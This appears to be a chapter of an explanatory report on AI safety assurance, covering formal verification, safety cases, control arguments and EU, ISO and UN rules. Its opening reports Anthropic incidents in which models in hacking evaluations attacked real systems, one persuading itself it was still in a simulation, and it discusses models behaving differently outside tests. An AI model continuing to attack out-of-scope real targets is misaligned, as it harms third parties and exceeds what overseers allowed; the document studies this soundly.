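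In Anthropic's incidents, the models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of a test. Three models reacted differently when they met evidence that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised this in all four of its runs but continued. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
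- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

The research model was the newest, so the pattern is consistent with newer models responding better. Anthropic warns against concluding much from it, because these were three separate incidents and not a controlled comparison.

Testers can remove clues that give a test away and watch for signs that a model has noticed it is being tested. But more realistic tests may make it harder for a model to tell when it has reached a real system. Anthropic points out that hacking tests often include realistic details, so looking real isn't clear evidence that a target is real. Stating clearly which systems are in scope would help, and Anthropic thinks it would probably have prevented the incidents.

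A safeguard that does not depend on the model's behaviour at all, such as Baheri and Wei's filter, is a stronger defence. A model that can act only through that filter gains nothing by behaving well during tests.

### The dispute over proofs

Some researchers argue that AI systems able to cause great harm need mathematical guarantees. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out the case in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They propose three components:

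1. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
2. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
3. A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model.

The guarantee may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. The world model may also include uncertainty, much as the uncertainty sets in earlier sections do. Supporters argue that tests can never cover everything a very capable system might do, and that society already demands quantitative limits on risk from aircraft and nuclear reactors.

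Andrew Dickson replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that its conclusions about the physical world are only as good as the model connecting the two. To prove that a machine never produces a dangerous piece of DNA, for instance, someone would need a model of what any piece of DNA does in a human body. He doubts that researchers will soon have models this detailed, or measurements accurate enough to use them. Specifications are also difficult to write, because "causes no serious harm" is much harder to define than "stays in the corridor".

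Supporters can answer that a model doesn't have to be detailed if it is cautious. For example, a verifier needs no model of the body to reject every piece of DNA that is not on an approved list. But such caution also rules out useful actions, as it did for the car that was safe only when parked. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether researchers can build models that are cautious enough to trust and precise enough to allow useful work, which may vary by task.

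For now, the critics are right about the most advanced systems. Casper and colleagues write that current methods can't provide strong guarantees about how these systems behave. Three members of their report's steering committee, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The two positions are compatible because that paper presents a research programme and does not claim to have finished it.

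Proving properties of the software around the model is a more modest goal. A rule such as "no data leaves this computer except through this channel" is far easier to write down than a definition of harm. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among AI security priorities. The paper's example is preventing unauthorised data transfers. The paper discloses that two of the co-authors' companies could profit from its recommendations. One of those companies, Irregular, was also Anthropic's partner in the evaluations that went wrong.

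Those evaluations show that even this approach has limits. Both companies believed that their environment was sealed, so a proof that assumed this would have been valid but useless. A useful proof would have had to include a check of the actual environment.

### Combining evidence in a safety case

Each kind of evidence has gaps, so developers in several industries combine different kinds in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system poses an acceptably low risk in a particular use. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence.

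Suppose an operator claims that its drone leaves its corridor on fewer than 1 flight in 10,000, or 0.01%. A proof shows that the safety filter always keeps the drone in its corridor if the wind stays below 12 m/s and the motors deliver their rated thrust. The operator then has to show that these assumptions rarely fail. If wind records show that the wind reaches 12 m/s on at most 0.004% of flights, and motor tests show that thrust falls short on at most 0.003%, then the drone leaves its corridor on at most 0.007% of flights, which is below the claimed 0.01%.

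By the rule of three, those two limits require 75,000 flights' worth of wind records and 100,000 clean motor tests. Testing the whole drone directly would require only 30,000 clean flights. The proof saves work only if evidence about its assumptions is easier to get than those flights, as it may be when a weather service has already kept records for decades. Even then, the total holds only if nothing outside the proof, such as a sensor fault, can cause a failure.

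Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapt the idea to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer might argue that its system cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one. Minimax testing best suits the argument about control measures, because testers can assume the model is hostile and search for a way past the controls. The argument about trustworthiness depends much more on whether the model behaves the same way outside tests.

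Dai and colleagues also treat assurance as a property of the deployed system. A good model is necessary, but the operator must also be able to detect failures, recover from them and inspect what happened. A safety case that covers only the period before deployment leaves out most of these requirements.

### What the law and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Providers must make these systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may involve backup or fail-safe plans. They must also take suitable measures against attacks such as corrupting the training data or designing inputs to cause mistakes. The article doesn't require a provider to search for the worst case or calculate a bound.

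Article 15 does not yet apply. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Cars and aircraft fall mostly under their own safety laws, so Article 15 will not directly govern a self-driving car.

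Article 55 of the Act comes closer to requiring a search. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must carry out and document adversarial testing to identify serious risks, but the article doesn't specify how strong the attacker must be or what a provider may conclude when the attacker fails.

Standards for automated vehicles mostly require a convincing argument that the vehicle is safe. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera misreads a scene. Developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and must argue that the remaining risk, including from unknown scenarios, is acceptable. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a full safety case. Developers may use worst-case search as evidence under either standard, but neither requires it.

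United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, is closer to a worst-case requirement. It states that such a system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. If a slower vehicle cuts in, for example, the car must avoid hitting it whenever the time to collision is more than

$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds}$$

In this formula, v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula assumes that the car takes 0.35 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At a difference of 10 m/s, the car must cope with any such cut-in that leaves it more than about 1.2 seconds, if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for long enough. The regulation therefore defines an uncertainty set and requires the car to be safe throughout it. But approval tests only sample that set, and the regulation doesn't require a search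 for its worst point.

The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles include a guideline of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that its vehicles met that rate. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would take almost three and a half years to log those hours, and after each significant software update the manufacturer would have to ask whether the earlier hours still counted.
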